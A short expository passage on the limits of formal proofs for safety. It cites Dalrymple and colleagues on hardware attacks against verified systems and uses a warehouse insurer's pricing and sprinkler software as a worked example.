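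Even proofs about software depend on a model of the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They still expect proofs to be practical for some narrow physical safeguards, such as DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted locations.

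The warehouse insurer could ask for a proof that its pricing software implements the documented formula, and another that the building's control software never closes the sprinkler valves during an alarm. It could also have a checker verify the step from the two 1% figures to the bound of 1 in 10,000. The figures have to come from evidence, which for the second means testing sprinklers in real fires.
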